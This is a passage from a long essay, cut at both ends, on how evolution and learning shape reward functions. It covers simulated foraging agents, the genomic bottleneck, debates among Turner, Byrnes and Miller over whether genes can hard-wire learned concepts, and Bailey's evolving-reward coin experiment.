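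The inherited reward for a half-open lid lasts however many boxes turn out to be empty. If the animal instead inherited only a high starting prediction for opening boxes, that prediction would fade without food, even in a slow learner. With α = 0.01, a value of 1 falls below 0.01 after 500 unrewarded openings, long before the food comes. Singh and colleagues make the same point about "shaping rewards", which engineers add to speed up learning without changing which policy is best. These rewards are equivalent to starting predictions and also fade with experience.

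### A bird that has to keep looking

In their second experiment, a simulated bird searches a three-by-three grid in which each row is a dead-end corridor. A single worm lies at the end of one corridor, and the bird can detect it only when on the same square. Whenever the bird eats the worm, another appears at random at the end of one of the other two corridors, so the route to food changes after every meal.

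This bird plans ahead with a learned model of the world, but the model assumes that whatever the bird senses at the moment is all it needs to know. It cannot represent the fact that the worm is never where the bird last ate. After finding food in one place, the bird expects to find food there again. The experimenters gave it the reward function

r = β<sub>F</sub>φ<sub>F</sub> + β<sub>c</sub>(1 − 1/c)

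where φ<sub>F</sub> is 1 if the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and c is the number of steps since it last took this action on this square. The second term is a reward for doing something it has not done lately. It is 0.5 if c = 2 and 0.9 if c = 10.

When rewarded only for eating, the bird got stuck and ate an average of 1.09 worms in 10,000 steps. A bird that moved at random ate 60.5. With the best weights, 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for novelty, the bird ate 408.7. It still had the same faulty model and false expectations, but the novelty reward was strong enough to keep it searching one corridor after another.

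This is good evidence for the rival view, because a fixed reward coped with a change that the bird's learning could not keep up with. It is weaker evidence about what selection would produce, because the experimenters searched over only two weights and had chosen the novelty term expecting it to help. A population of real birds would first need a mutation that made novelty rewarding.

The framework also allows reward to depend on everything that has happened to the animal so far. The bird's reward for visiting a square drops after a visit and recovers within a few steps, so it resembles satiety more than reward revision. But an inherited reward function could also include a rule for imprinting, so the best one might contain a rule for learning new rewards.

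### Goals that evolve

Singh and colleagues found their reward functions by trying thousands of candidates, but in nature mutation and selection have to find them. *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) simulates this with agents on a grid that contains plants, predators, walls, and trees for shelter. Each agent inherits two small neural networks, which turn input numbers into output numbers through adjustable connections. The *action network* selects the agent's moves. The *evaluation network* turns what the agent senses into one number that rates how good its situation is. If the number rises after a move, the agent becomes more likely to make that move in similar situations, and if it falls, less likely. Learning changes the action network, but the evaluation network stays the same for life.

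They reported their original results without statistical tests or many of the settings needed to repeat the work. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the simulation and ran 4,000 trials for each kind of agent, stopping a trial after 2,000 steps if any agents were still alive. Populations with both learning and evolution lasted 1,075 steps on average. Those with learning but no inheritance lasted 1,015, and those with evolution but no learning lasted 837, slightly less than agents that moved at random (864).

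Learning clearly helped, but inheriting goals from successful parents seems to have added little. Without any inheritance, populations of learners survived only about 60 fewer steps. Most populations died out before the end of the 2,000 steps, so selection had little time to improve their goals. The design of the agents mattered more. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the networks with short lists of rules, populations with both learning and evolution lasted 1,277 steps.

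Ackley and Littman also noticed how a bad goal can survive. An agent born able to evade predators does not need to learn how, so it does no worse if its evaluation network would have taught it the wrong thing. Damoulas, Cos-Aguilera and colleagues, in *Valency for Adaptive Homeostatic Agents*, quote them as writing that the action network had apparently "shielded the maladapted learning network from the fitness function". This is a problem for the rival view because selection may not have tested an inherited reward for many generations, and the animal could come to rely on that reward just when a change has made its inherited actions useless.

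Damoulas and colleagues conclude that genes should not specify actions at all if the environment keeps changing. Their simulated animals have one or two bodily levels, such as energy, that fall over time. Each action raises a level by 0.1, lowers it by 0.1 or leaves it unchanged. Some animals inherit a reward function for changes in these levels and use Q-learning to find out which actions produce those changes. Others inherit the values of actions directly and do not learn.

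The experimenters then reversed the effects of the actions in every generation, so that actions that had supplied energy now used it up. After some early fluctuations, the learners produced animals with the maximum score in generation after generation. The animals with inherited action values never adapted. Even when the reversals came only once in 600 generations, their fitness dropped suddenly each time.

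This is purely a change in route, because a full store of energy was always good and only the means of filling it changed. But the test favoured the learners, because they practised for at least 10,000 rounds before the experimenters scored them, and their early mistakes did not count against them. An animal that could starve while still finding out which actions had reversed would gain less from learning.

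### Why a wrong evaluation can be useful

Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, thought Ackley and Littman had made the evaluation network's task too easy, because its inputs included the agent's health and energy, which determined who died and who reproduced. Batali and Grundy's simulations have 16 states and four actions, and each visit to a state adds −1, 0 or 1 to the agent's fitness. The agent senses only the number of its current state, as four binary digits, and never receives any information about fitness.

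They built three such worlds. In *count-flip*, an action flips one digit of the state's number, and the good states are those with exactly two 1s. In *mod-inc*, an action adds 0, 1, 2 or 3 to the number, and states are bad, neutral and good in rotation. In *small-world*, each action moves the agent forward by one to three states, and every fourth state is good and the next one is bad.

For each world, they measured how hard it is to tell good states from bad ones, to predict what an action will do, and to choose the right action. They then let populations of 60 agents evolve. The table shows these measures, where higher numbers mean harder. It also shows the average fitness after 200 generations for agents that inherited fixed actions and for agents that learned with an inherited evaluation network. The learners went through all the states 500 times, and the mistakes they made while learning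 counted against their fitness.

| World | Telling good states from bad | Predicting results | Choosing actions | Fitness with inherited actions | Fitness with learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count-flip | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Mod-inc | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Small-world | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

Only the difference in small-world was statistically significant. Batali and Grundy explain that in small-world it is fairly easy to tell which states are good and to predict what an action will do, but harder to work out directly which action is best. It therefore helps to divide the problem, so that selection shapes the evaluation network and each agent learns to reach the states that the network rates highly. In the other two worlds, the parts are too hard for this division to be worthwhile. A second design for learning agents also did better than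 its non-learning version in small-world, but a third did not.

The rival view's division of labour is therefore not always an advantage. However, these worlds never changed, so selection could also improve the inherited actions. In small-world, what early generations had to learn became largely innate in later ones. If the results of actions had changed between generations while the same states remained good, learners would presumably have done better by comparison in all three worlds.

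The evaluation networks that evolved were inaccurate in a useful way. In one agent from small-world, the network scored the good states close to 1, on a scale from 0 to 1, and most of the bad states close to 0. But it also gave high scores to states 2, 10 and 14, which are neutral. From state 12, an agent can reach only state 13, which is bad, and states 14 and 15, which are neutral. Before learning, this agent usually went to 13. Because its network overrated state 14, the agent learned to go there instead.

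The agent might have learned less from a more accurate network. These agents treat a score above 0.5 as success and anything lower as failure. If only the good states scored above 0.5, every move from state 12 would count as a failure, and the agent would have no reason to settle on a harmless one. The best reward for a given learner therefore need not measure fitness accurately. Singh and colleagues found the same with thirst and novelty.

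### Food, movement and poison

Experimenters usually decide which agents reproduce by ranking them. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, let births and deaths depend on each agent's energy and age. Their agents have round bodies and move about a flat arena to find food. Food supplies energy, and moving uses it up. An agent's reward is

r = w<sub>food</sub>n + 0.01w<sub>act</sub>|a|

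where n is the number of food items it has just eaten and |a| is how hard it is pushing itself along. A child inherits its parent's two weights with small random changes, and occasionally a large one. The weights then stay fixed, and each newborn has to learn to move from scratch.

The simulation began with 50 agents whose weights were close to zero and ran for about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations. In all five runs, nearly every agent ended up with a positive reward for food. Most food weights were above 4, where the allowed range was −10 to 10. The weight for movement became slightly negative in three runs, as one would expect if selection favoured saving energy, but strongly positive in the other two. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that enjoying movement helps newborns, who have not yet found any food to learn from, but hinders them once they can forage. They suggest that rewards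 may need to change between childhood and adulthood. An inherited timetable could make that change without learning, just as bodily state alters the reward for salt.

Rewards evolved much less where life was easy. In a smaller arena with the same supply of food, agents lived about 19 times as long, the food weight rose only slightly and the movement weight showed no clear trend. The results were similar when all the food grew around the centre of the arena. The researchers then moved the patch of food from corner to corner, each time the agents had eaten 1,000 items. The food weight evolved much as it had in the original arena, and the movement weight was mostly negative in all five runs. Moving the food changed the route to it without making it less valuable, and a strong inherited reward for food still evolved.

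In one experiment, the arena also contained poison, which drained an agent's energy and had its own reward weight. Agents could tell it apart from ordinary food, and it was harmful in every generation. Surprisingly, in most runs the agents still evolved a positive reward for eating it, although a smaller one than for food. In another experiment, with items that supplied only a fifth of the usual energy, the evolved weight for eating them ranged from negative to positive.

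Selection can evidently leave an inherited reward badly wrong even when nothing changes. The poison took away less energy than a meal supplied, and there was plenty of proper food, so errors of this kind may do too little harm for selection to remove them. But if the agents had had an innate reward for gaining energy, as in Damoulas and colleagues' simulation, eating poison would have been unrewarding from the start, with no need for a separate weight.

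### The changes that remain

A reward for energy would not protect an animal from a berry that causes infertility. Suppose sweet berries are nourishing in 70% of generations and cause infertility in the rest. Suppose also that an animal can learn which kind of generation it is in with 90% reliability, and comes to like or dislike sweetness accordingly. By the same inequality as for learned choices, this animal does better than one with an inherited liking for sweetness, provided that learning doesn't reduce its fitness too much.

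But the learner needs some sign of which kind of generation it is in. If the sign is always the same, like an early frost before a harsh year, an inherited rule can respond to it. If the sign varies, the learner may still learn that it predicts something innately unpleasant, such as the distress of its relatives. A fixed reward function is enough in both cases. And if the learner experiences no sign at all, learning new rewards is no better than guessing.

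Fixed rewards work less well when an animal gets good information early but has to act on it for a long time before anything confirms it. Imagine a variant of the late-food experiment with a hundred kinds of container, in which the adults of each generation feed from a different kind. A young animal can see which kind the adults use, but every container it opens will be empty until it grows up. An inherited reward for opening one kind, such as boxes, would usually train it on the wrong container, while a reward for opening every kind would spread its practice over all hundred. It could learn from the adults to expect food in one kind, but that expectation would fade as it kept opening empty containers. Leaving the containers alone until adulthood would preserve the expectation but give it no practice.

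A learned reward for opening whatever the adults open would last until the food came. None of these simulations included an agent that could learn such a reward, although imprinting suggests that some animals can do something similar. The reward's persistence is also a risk, because a young animal that picked the wrong container would continue to enjoy opening it, however many times it found nothing inside.

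## What a genome can and cannot specify

Selection could not prepare the young animal for the right container, and it cannot prepare any animal for a particular thing that none of its ancestors met. There are two other reasons to doubt that genes can specify everything an animal should want. A genome can store only a limited amount of information, and people care about many things they can think of only with concepts their brains form after birth. Each reason could hold without the others, and they support different conclusions.

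### Too little storage

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compares what the human genome can hold with the size of the brain's wiring diagram. The genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA. There are four kinds, so each letter carries two bits, and the genome holds at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, a little under one gigabyte. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with over 1,000 connections each, or about 10¹⁴ connections. Picking one target out of 10¹¹ neurons takes about 37 bits (the logarithm of 10¹¹ to base 2), so a full list of connections would need

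10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

That is about 600,000 times more than the genome could hold, even if every letter described the brain. Zador calls this constraint the *genomic bottleneck*. Some small animals don't face it. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and its genome has ample room to list them all.

Zador argues that most animal behaviour is innate. A genome can contain rules for wiring a brain instead of a list of connections, and a rule can be very short. "Connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size. Zador's examples of what such rules can produce include the burrows of deer mice, which differ in length and complexity between closely related species. Young mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

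Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested how much ability can pass through a small genome. They trained an artificial neural network with about 636,000 adjustable numbers to recognise handwritten digits. A much smaller network acted as its genome, taking the labels of any two neurons in the large network and producing the strength of the connection between them. The researchers repeatedly trained the large network a little, fitted the small one to the result, and rebuilt the large one from the small one.

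A network rebuilt from a genome of 1,973 numbers, 322 times smaller than the network it described, recognised 94% of new digits before any further practice. A fully trained network recognised 98%, and guessing would give 10%. With a genome of 613 numbers, the rebuilt network recognised 79%. Another network that played a video game kept nearly all its skill when the researchers compressed it about 3,500-fold.

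These ratios are far below 600,000. The method also has an advantage over real evolution, because what each network learned went directly into the next genome, whereas nothing an animal learns rewrites its DNA. But the experiment shows that a small genome can hold a lot of innate ability. *Complex computation from developmental priors* also treats wiring rules as a way to encode innate behaviour, and mentions newly hatched turtles heading for the sea. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) describes development as the process that expands the compressed information.

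A reward function also needs much less storage than a brain. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, guesses that describing our innate rewards would take thousands of lines of simplified computer code, while describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions. Assuming 50 bytes per line, 5,000 lines would take 250 kilobytes, about 0.03% of the genome's capacity. The genome therefore has room for a long and detailed list of innate rewards, but not for a separate entry for everything a person might come to love.

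### Things no ancestor met

Byrnes says he likes a certain brand of chocolate, the Charles River and a neighbour called Dani. There cannot be genes for liking these in particular. But genes that affect taste probably contribute to his liking for the chocolate, and genes that affect his sense of beauty probably contribute to his liking for the river. An innate reward for a property, such as sweetness, applies to every new thing that has it, much as Robson's inherited utilities applied to gambles that no ancestor had faced.

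New things are a problem when they have a property that animals innately want but lack the benefit that used to come with it. Artificial sweeteners, for example, taste sweet but provide few or no calories. This is the change in worth described in the previous section. Most novelty changes only how an animal gets a reward. In Zador's example, an animal inherits a tendency to look for trees but has to learn where the local fruit groves are.

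Shuvaev and colleagues also found that specific inherited knowledge can be a handicap when the task changes. A network initially able to recognise digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than a network with random connections, apparently because it first had to unlearn the digits. In another test, they trained a network on colour photographs of subjects such as aeroplanes and cats, then gave parts of it to networks that had to read house numbers. The first two layers, which pick up general visual features, helped with the new task, and helped more when compressed than when copied directly. The last two layers were specific to the photographs, and networks that inherited only these learned more slowly than networks that inherited nothing.

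These networks inherited an ability to recognise images, not a reward function. If rewards are similar, which seems plausible, selection in a changing world should favour innate rewards for general properties over innate rewards for particular things. Each animal would then have a reason to learn which particular things have those properties, and learned value is enough for that.

### Finding a concept in a grown brain

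Neither storage nor novelty explains why genes would be unable to make us afraid of death. Death is older than brains, and "fear death" is a short instruction. In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that there is a different obstacle. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. People have to learn the concept of death. The brain networks that will hold it are mostly random in their fine details at the start of life.
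2. The concept does not form in a predictable place. Different neurons will represent it in different people.
3. A hard-wired circuit that makes us afraid whenever we think about death would have to connect to those neurons, or recognise their activity in some other way.
4. Genes build such circuits by following rules that cannot depend on where one person's learning will later put a concept.

It follows that genes cannot directly make us afraid of death as such. Turner thought that genes also cannot directly specify circuits that respond when people think about their families, notice that someone is cheating them, or judge that someone has higher status.

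He compared the problem to that of a programmer who wants an artificial neural network to value trees, and expects it to form a concept of a tree during training. Before training starts, the programmer would have to write code that reads off the network's estimate of how many trees there are. But the programmer cannot know in advance which parts of the network will represent trees, or how.

The argument does not apply to signals from the senses. The nerve cells that carry signals out of the eye are in predictable places, so genes could connect them to a crude face detector, and the detector to reward. Turner concluded that we inherit fairly simple circuits of this kind and the machinery for learning, and that our more abstract values develop from these.

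To support the second step, Turner pointed to people who have been blind from birth. Areas of their brains take on very different functions than in sighted people, so their brains probably represent other people in different places. An inherited circuit that detected thoughts about people only in the usual place would miss them. If our concern for others depended on such a circuit, people blind from birth should lack that concern, but they have it.

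Turner thought it unlikely but possible that evolution had found a way round the obstacle. He first put the chance that it had evolved a circuit for detecting thoughts about other people at under 4%. He later gave about 8%, and then 3%, for the broader possibility that genes have access to several interesting kinds of thought. These estimates are personal judgements.

### How a crude detector can train a reaction

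Turner drew heavily on Byrnes's account of the brain. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2022), Byrnes proposes that over 90% of the brain by volume is a *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex, the cerebellum and the amygdala. This subsystem inherits its broad layout but has to learn its contents. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is a *steering subsystem* of inherited circuits, including those that produce innate rewards.

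*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026) offers some anatomical support. Recent surveys of brain cells have found the greatest variety of neurons in regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, although the cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons. This is what we would expect if the steering circuits are specialised and the learning areas consist of similar units repeated many times. It is only indirect evidence about what the cortex contains at birth. Zador points out that monkeys raised without seeing a face prefer faces the first time they see them, though a simple detector in the brainstem could explain this.

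Byrnes accepts that inherited reactions must somehow become attached to learned concepts. He calls this the symbol grounding problem and proposes a solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). In the case of fear of spiders, the brainstem has an inherited detector for small things that skitter. It is inaccurate, since a centipede can set it off and a motionless spider may not. When it fires, it makes the person jittery and turns their eyes and attention to whatever is moving.

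Another part of the brain, probably in or near the amygdala, learns to predict the jitteriness from what the cortex is representing. Let w be the strength of its link from the concept "spider" to the reaction. If each sighting corrects half of the prediction error, w rises from 0 to 0.875 over three sightings, just as the value of picking blue berries did. The prediction can then set off the reaction by itself. If someone says there is a spider behind you, the word activates the concept and you feel a reaction of strength 0.875, although nothing has triggered the detector.

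Byrnes suggests that when the detector fires, the brainstem first forces the cortex to attend to the spider, and lets the predictor learn only while the person is attending to what they see. Without this shift of attention, a person who was daydreaming about Taylor Swift when the detector fired would learn to feel jittery about her.

Genes have to specify the detector, the reaction and how the predictor learns, but not which neurons will represent spiders, because the predictor learns to link the reaction to whichever neurons come to represent them. Byrnes is confident about this part of his account, but less confident about using it to explain social instincts.

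Turner was right that an inherited circuit cannot come already connected to a learned concept, but an inherited reaction can become attached to any learned concept that reliably occurs together with a crude sensory sign. Spiders and faces have such signs, while the abstract idea of death has no obvious one, although cliffs, loud noises and pain could be signs of many particular dangers. Byrnes and Turner both doubt that people inherit a specific fear of death.

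### Pointing by examples

One critic of Turner's argument replied that genes could pick out a concept without encoding where it is in the brain. For example, the genome could contain a few compressed pictures of trees. Once the brain has matured, some inherited process could present the pictures to it and find the neurons that respond most strongly. The pictures would only have to fit the tree concept better than any other concept, not define exactly what counts as a tree.

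The critic thought even death could be identified this way, as the thing that follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and stops other creatures from doing anything. Small children often put themselves in danger without apparent fear, which would make sense if they can't fear death until they have formed the concept of it.

Ten one-kilobyte pictures would take up almost none of the genome, but nobody has described how a grown brain would run the search. Illness and unconsciousness are also learned concepts, so they would be just as hard for genes to locate. Turner's collaborator Quintin Pope added that children often need to be told that death is bad, and that it is not just a long sleep. An inherited aversion should appear as soon as they understand what death is. Pope's simpler explanation is that nearly everyone dislikes the idea of dying because death would put an end to everything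 else they want.

Byrnes's spider circuit also points to a concept by examples, but the examples come from the world. Each time the detector fires, the brain gets another example of something that should trigger the reaction. The critic therefore seems right that a concept's location need not be known in advance, and Turner seems right that the connection must be learned.

Other critics made a similar point about imprinting, in which crude inherited circuits guide what a duckling learns. Turner replied that imprinting begins with direct sensory signals, so it never involved inaccessible information. That is true of how imprinting starts but not of its result, a strong attachment to one individual that the duckling had to learn to recognise.

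Genes can also use signals from inside the body. Long before the cortex evolved, animals had circuits that controlled hunger, temperature and mating. If the newer parts of the brain learn partly by predicting what these circuits will do, many of the concepts they learn will become linked to bodily reactions without any further mechanism. For example, just thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon can produce bodily fear. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that it gives genes access to abstract ideas.

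### Heritable values

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller, also in 2022, made a different kind of objection to *shard theory*, the wider account of human values that Turner and Pope had developed. He considered it a version of the old idea that the mind begins as a blank slate, and argued that it conflicts with decades of research on twins and adopted children.

This research measures *heritability*, the fraction of a trait's variation within a population that is associated with genetic differences. Miller cites a 2015 analysis of 17,804 traits and over 14 million pairs of twins, in which the average heritability was 0.49. Political values have a heritability of about 0.4. Religious and moral values, tastes in food and preferences in partners are also partly heritable.

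These findings are strong evidence that genes influence what people value, but they do not show that the content of a value is hard-wired. Suppose that a person's support for a new political party equals 0.6 times an inherited liking for order, plus the effects of experience. If the liking for order has a variance of 1 across the population and experience adds a variance of 0.54, the heritability of support for the party is

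0.6² / (0.6² + 0.54) = 0.36 / 0.90 = 0.4

Nobody's genes contain anything about a particular political party, which might be only a year old. An innate reward can have a heritability of zero. If everyone inherits the same liking for sweetness and only experience makes their tastes differ, none of the variation is genetic.

Miller also argued that if genes only set up a few rewards before birth, their influence should fade as people gain experience. Yet the heritability of many traits rises with age. For intelligence, it rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. Byrnes replied that he would expect a rise. A child with an innate tendency to find authoritarian ideas attractive may never come across any. By adulthood she has met more people and read more, so she has had more chances to find whatever suits her innate rewards. Innate rewards can also change on an inherited timetable,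 as sexual desire does at puberty, with no need for learning.

Miller's most basic objection was that genes don't have to search the brain for anything, just as they don't have to search the body for a heart. Genetic variants that happen to build better hearts spread, and variants that build a better fear of death should spread too. This explains how selection could improve such a fear, but Turner was asking how the finished circuit would work. He agreed that selection has made people good at avoiding death. It could have done so through innate reactions to pain, heights and loud noises, without any circuit that responds to the idea of death.

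Miller is more persuasive about how rich the inherited part is. Turner and Pope called our inherited reward circuitry "crude", but the argument about access doesn't require that. Byrnes, who shares most of their assumptions, said he would not have used the word. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he estimates that humans have dozens of innate drives. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* likewise suggests that evolution built many specific training signals for different parts of the cortex. Heritable differences in any of these drives or signals could lead to heritable differences in values, including values that people can only acquire by learning.

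### Learned value or a new reward?

The argument about access is a good reason to think that much of what people want has learned content, but a much weaker reason to think that their reward functions change. Turner's own conclusion is close to the main rival view. If people dislike the thought of dying for the reason Pope gave, the rule that produces r can be the same as it was at birth.

The argument holds even in an unchanging world. If our surroundings had stayed the same for a million years, each child would still have to form the concept of death, and the neurons involved would still differ from one child to the next.

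The learned fear of spiders is harder to classify. It looks like learned value, because the predictor learns to predict an innate reaction, so it should fade if the detector stops firing when spiders appear. With w at 0.875, one such encounter would lower w to about 0.44. But in Byrnes's account, the predictor can also trigger the reaction it predicts. If the brain then treats this reaction as confirmation, the error is 0.875 − 0.875 = 0, and the fear will not fade however many harmless spiders the person meets. If the reaction also carries a negative reward, experience has in effect changed the reward function.

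Byrnes's account of sympathy comes closer to reward revision. He suggests that innate detectors for things like faces and voices tell the steering subsystem when we are thinking about another person. For a fraction of a second, the brain then stops attending to its own bodily signals. A predictor that learned from our own pleasure and displeasure now responds to how the other person seems to feel. We can write the resulting reward roughly as

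r = f × a × p

where p is how pleased the other person seems, from −1 to 1, a is how important the encounter feels, and f runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend. Suppose that a = 1 and your colleague Zoe seems fairly pleased, with p = 0.5. If f is 0 because you have only just met her, her pleasure brings you no reward. If she has become a friend and f is 0.8, it brings 0.4. If you have fallen out and f is −0.8, it brings −0.4, and you would rather see her unhappy.

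The formula is inherited, but experience sets the value of f for each person, so Zoe's smile comes to produce a different amount of reward even when your bodily state is the same. This would meet the criterion for reward revision if f is more than a forecast of what Zoe will do for you. Byrnes suggests that people become friends partly because good things happen around them, such as when they feed us when we are hungry, but he does not say what else influences f. He calls the proposal speculative and oversimplified.

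In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes discusses pride, which raises the question of how long a learned want can last without innate rewards to support it. In one example, Bob's friends admire people who know about wine, so Bob learns about it and enjoys their approval. Later he feels proud of his knowledge even when alone, because he can imagine how his friends would react. Alternatively, he may have enjoyed wine from the start, come to admire other people who love it, and then become proud of resembling them.

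If Bob moved somewhere where nobody cared about wine, his pride in knowing about it might wear off, which would mean it was learned value that depended on occasional real approval. If the pride lasted for good, it would be much more like a learned reward. Byrnes argues both sides of a similar question about honesty, and leans towards thinking that pride can sustain a motive even when there is no real chance of being caught, but only in certain conditions.

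Reward revision can happen without any learned concept. Byrnes contrasts learning from scratch with a change in a hard-wired circuit that has one adjustable setting, which certain experiences can shift more or less permanently. He thinks the hypothalamus probably contains many rules of this kind, possibly including one that makes an animal eat extra salt after it has repeatedly run short. If the salt itself becomes more rewarding, even when the animal has enough, the animal's reward function has changed. But the taste of salt reaches the brain through nerves in predictable places, so genes could have specified the whole rule in advance.

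## What guides a learner that changes its own rewards

A hard-wired rule that makes salt more rewarding after repeated shortages adjusts one setting for one reason, so selection can get the rule right over many generations. An animal that could learn to want many different things would have a harder problem. It can use its reward to judge whether a change to its policy was an improvement, but it cannot judge a change to its reward function in the same way. If moving a lid starts to give a reward of 0.2, an animal that moves lids will collect more reward than before, whether or not moving lids does it any good.

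Even if an animal noticed that its rewards were misguiding it, it would still have to find out what to want instead. Seeing a reward fail does not show how to change it, so *EvoRS* (2026), a method for revising the rewards that train AI systems, compares the effects of candidate changes.

### The regress argument

Batali and Grundy, whose simulated agents inherited a network for evaluating their situation, argue that an animal must have at least one innate evaluator to learn. Some evaluation of how the animal's behaviour affects its fitness must guide its learning. If the animal learned to make that evaluation, another evaluation must have guided that learning, and this series cannot go on for ever.

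Earlier writers tended not to explain how learners evolve a way to judge what benefits them. Baldwin treated the pleasant and the beneficial as the same, although animals had to evolve the tendency to find beneficial things pleasant. Batali and Grundy point out that in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation of the Baldwin effect, the experimenters did the evaluating. Their program ended the search when the switches were in the right combination.

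The argument shows that a chain of learning has an unlearned beginning, but the later links need not keep depending on it. Learned rewards therefore need not all be learned value, with their worth derived from the innate evaluator. A duckling, for example, inherits something like the rule "find rewarding whatever conspicuous moving thing you meet first". The rule is unlearned, but if the first such thing is a box, the duckling's attachment to that box does not seem to be a prediction that something else will follow.

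In the earlier notation, θ stands for whatever experience can alter in the reward function. Revision then follows some rule U:

θ ← θ + U(experience, θ)

An animal might also learn to change U, but by the same reasoning there must be an inherited rule somewhere. That rule can be a procedure with no standard of good and bad in it. The duckling follows the box without checking whether doing so is good for it. Selection favoured this rule over many generations in which the first moving thing was usually the mother. The premise that an evaluation must guide each change as it happens is therefore too strong. Revision needs an inherited starting point, and if it reliably benefits an animal, its results have probably been tested in the animal's own life or in its ancestors' lives.

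Tests within a life have an awkward consequence. Suppose an animal inherits a signal s for how well its body is doing. Each time it takes part in some new activity, it moves the reward for that activity, w, towards s:

w ← w + η(s − w)

If the activity stops doing the animal good, s drops to 0 and w fades from 1, as learned value does. If η is large, this takes only a few occasions, but if η is 0.01, w is still 0.37 after a hundred occasions. The new want therefore cannot be both independent of the old reward and quickly corrected by it. A small η might keep the young animal in the earlier example practising on empty containers until it grew up, but it would keep another animal at a useless activity for just as long.

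Built-in changes to rewards, such as those at puberty, avoid this problem because their results have already been through natural selection. But because these changes are inherited, they can produce only wants that suited earlier generations.

If many individuals try different wants, even wants that no ancestor had can be tested by survival. *Habitats* (2026) applies this idea to machines by keeping a population of reward functions, written as short programs, each paired with a policy trained on it. Surviving pairs enter the next generation unchanged, and all the variation comes from new reward programs. Agents don't have to judge their own reward functions, but they also don't revise them.

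### A world of coins

In RULE (Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation), rewards change with experience and survival still does the testing. Bailey (2025) describes this algorithm in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*. The simulated world contains plants and round creatures called Ents, which live for up to 200 seconds, eat, and reproduce by touching one another. An Ent's reward is

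r = θ<sub>food</sub>f + θ<sub>birth</sub>b + θ<sub>pain</sub>p + θ<sub>coin</sub>c

where f is the mass of food it has just eaten, b the number of offspring it has just had, p its pain, and c the number of coins it has picked up. (Three further terms, for other things that Ents can give each other, made little difference.) The coefficients start at 0.3 for food, 1 for birth, −1 for pain and 0.3 for coins. Coins are useless, and collecting them takes time and energy.

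Each Ent inherits its mother's coefficients, along with a table of how much reward of each kind an Ent should have accumulated by a given age, in bands of 20 seconds. Whenever an Ent gives birth, the program does the following:

1. It adds up the reward of each kind that the mother has received so far.
2. It compares each total with the one expected for her age.
3. If a total is higher than expected, it raises that coefficient by a fixed step β and the expectation by a fixed step α. If the total is lower, it reduces both by the same steps.
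4. It copies the new coefficients and expectations to the newborn.

The coefficient for pain never changes, which gives the others a fixed scale. For coins, β is 0.0114 and α is 0.00113. The offspring of a mother with a coin coefficient of 0.30 starts with 0.3114 if she has had more coin reward than expected and 0.2886 if she has had less. The size of the gap between actual and expected reward has no effect, so a line of Ents would need 27 reductions in a row to go from 0.30 to zero. In the algorithm as Bailey writes it, the mother's own coefficients change too, so rewards change a little within each life.

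None of these steps tests whether coins are good for Ents. A mother who has spent half her life collecting coins passes on a greater liking for them to any offspring she has. A harmful liking is corrected through differences in how many offspring mothers have. Suppose half the mothers collect more coins than expected and have one offspring each, while the other half collect fewer and have two. Of every three newborns, one gets an increase and two get a reduction, so the average change is −0.0038. At that rate, the average coefficient would fall from 0.30 to zero in about 79 generations. If both halves had the same number of offspring, the changes would cancel out.

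### What happened to the Ents

Bailey first trained the Ents with 10 coins falling every 10 seconds, until they could sustain a population. Bailey then froze their policy. Populations survived with up to 30 coins per 10 seconds but always died out at 50 or more, because the Ents neglected food and mating.

In the main experiment, the supply rose steadily from 10 coins per 10 seconds. By 10,000 seconds it had reached 107 in the slower version and 150 in the faster one, and it kept rising until the run ended at 20,000 seconds. The table shows how many populations survived, or how long they lasted on average if none did. "Evolution" means that heritable traits such as body size and lifespan could mutate.

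| What could change | Slower rise in coins | Faster rise in coins |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 10 (6,192 s) | 0 of 10 (5,020 s) |
| Evolution | 0 of 10 (4,940 s) | 0 of 10 (3,920 s) |
| Learning | 0 of 10 (9,970 s) | 0 of 10 (7,925 s) |
| Learning and evolution | 0 of 10 (8,930 s) | 0 of 10 (5,940 s) |
| Learning and RULE | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| Learning, RULE and evolution | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 (7,340 s) |

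Learning with fixed rewards helped populations last longer, but they all still died out. With RULE, the coin coefficient fell to about 0.03 or 0.04 in the surviving populations, while the food and birth coefficients stayed near their starting values. The Ents still picked up nearby coins but no longer left food or mates to get them.

Adding evolution had mixed effects. When coins increased slowly, the Ents evolved to be smaller and to live for 118 seconds instead of 200. Their numbers then grew so much that together they could collect nearly all the coins without dying out. When coins increased quickly, every population collapsed. Bailey suggests that harmful mutations spread through the population faster than RULE could correct its rewards.

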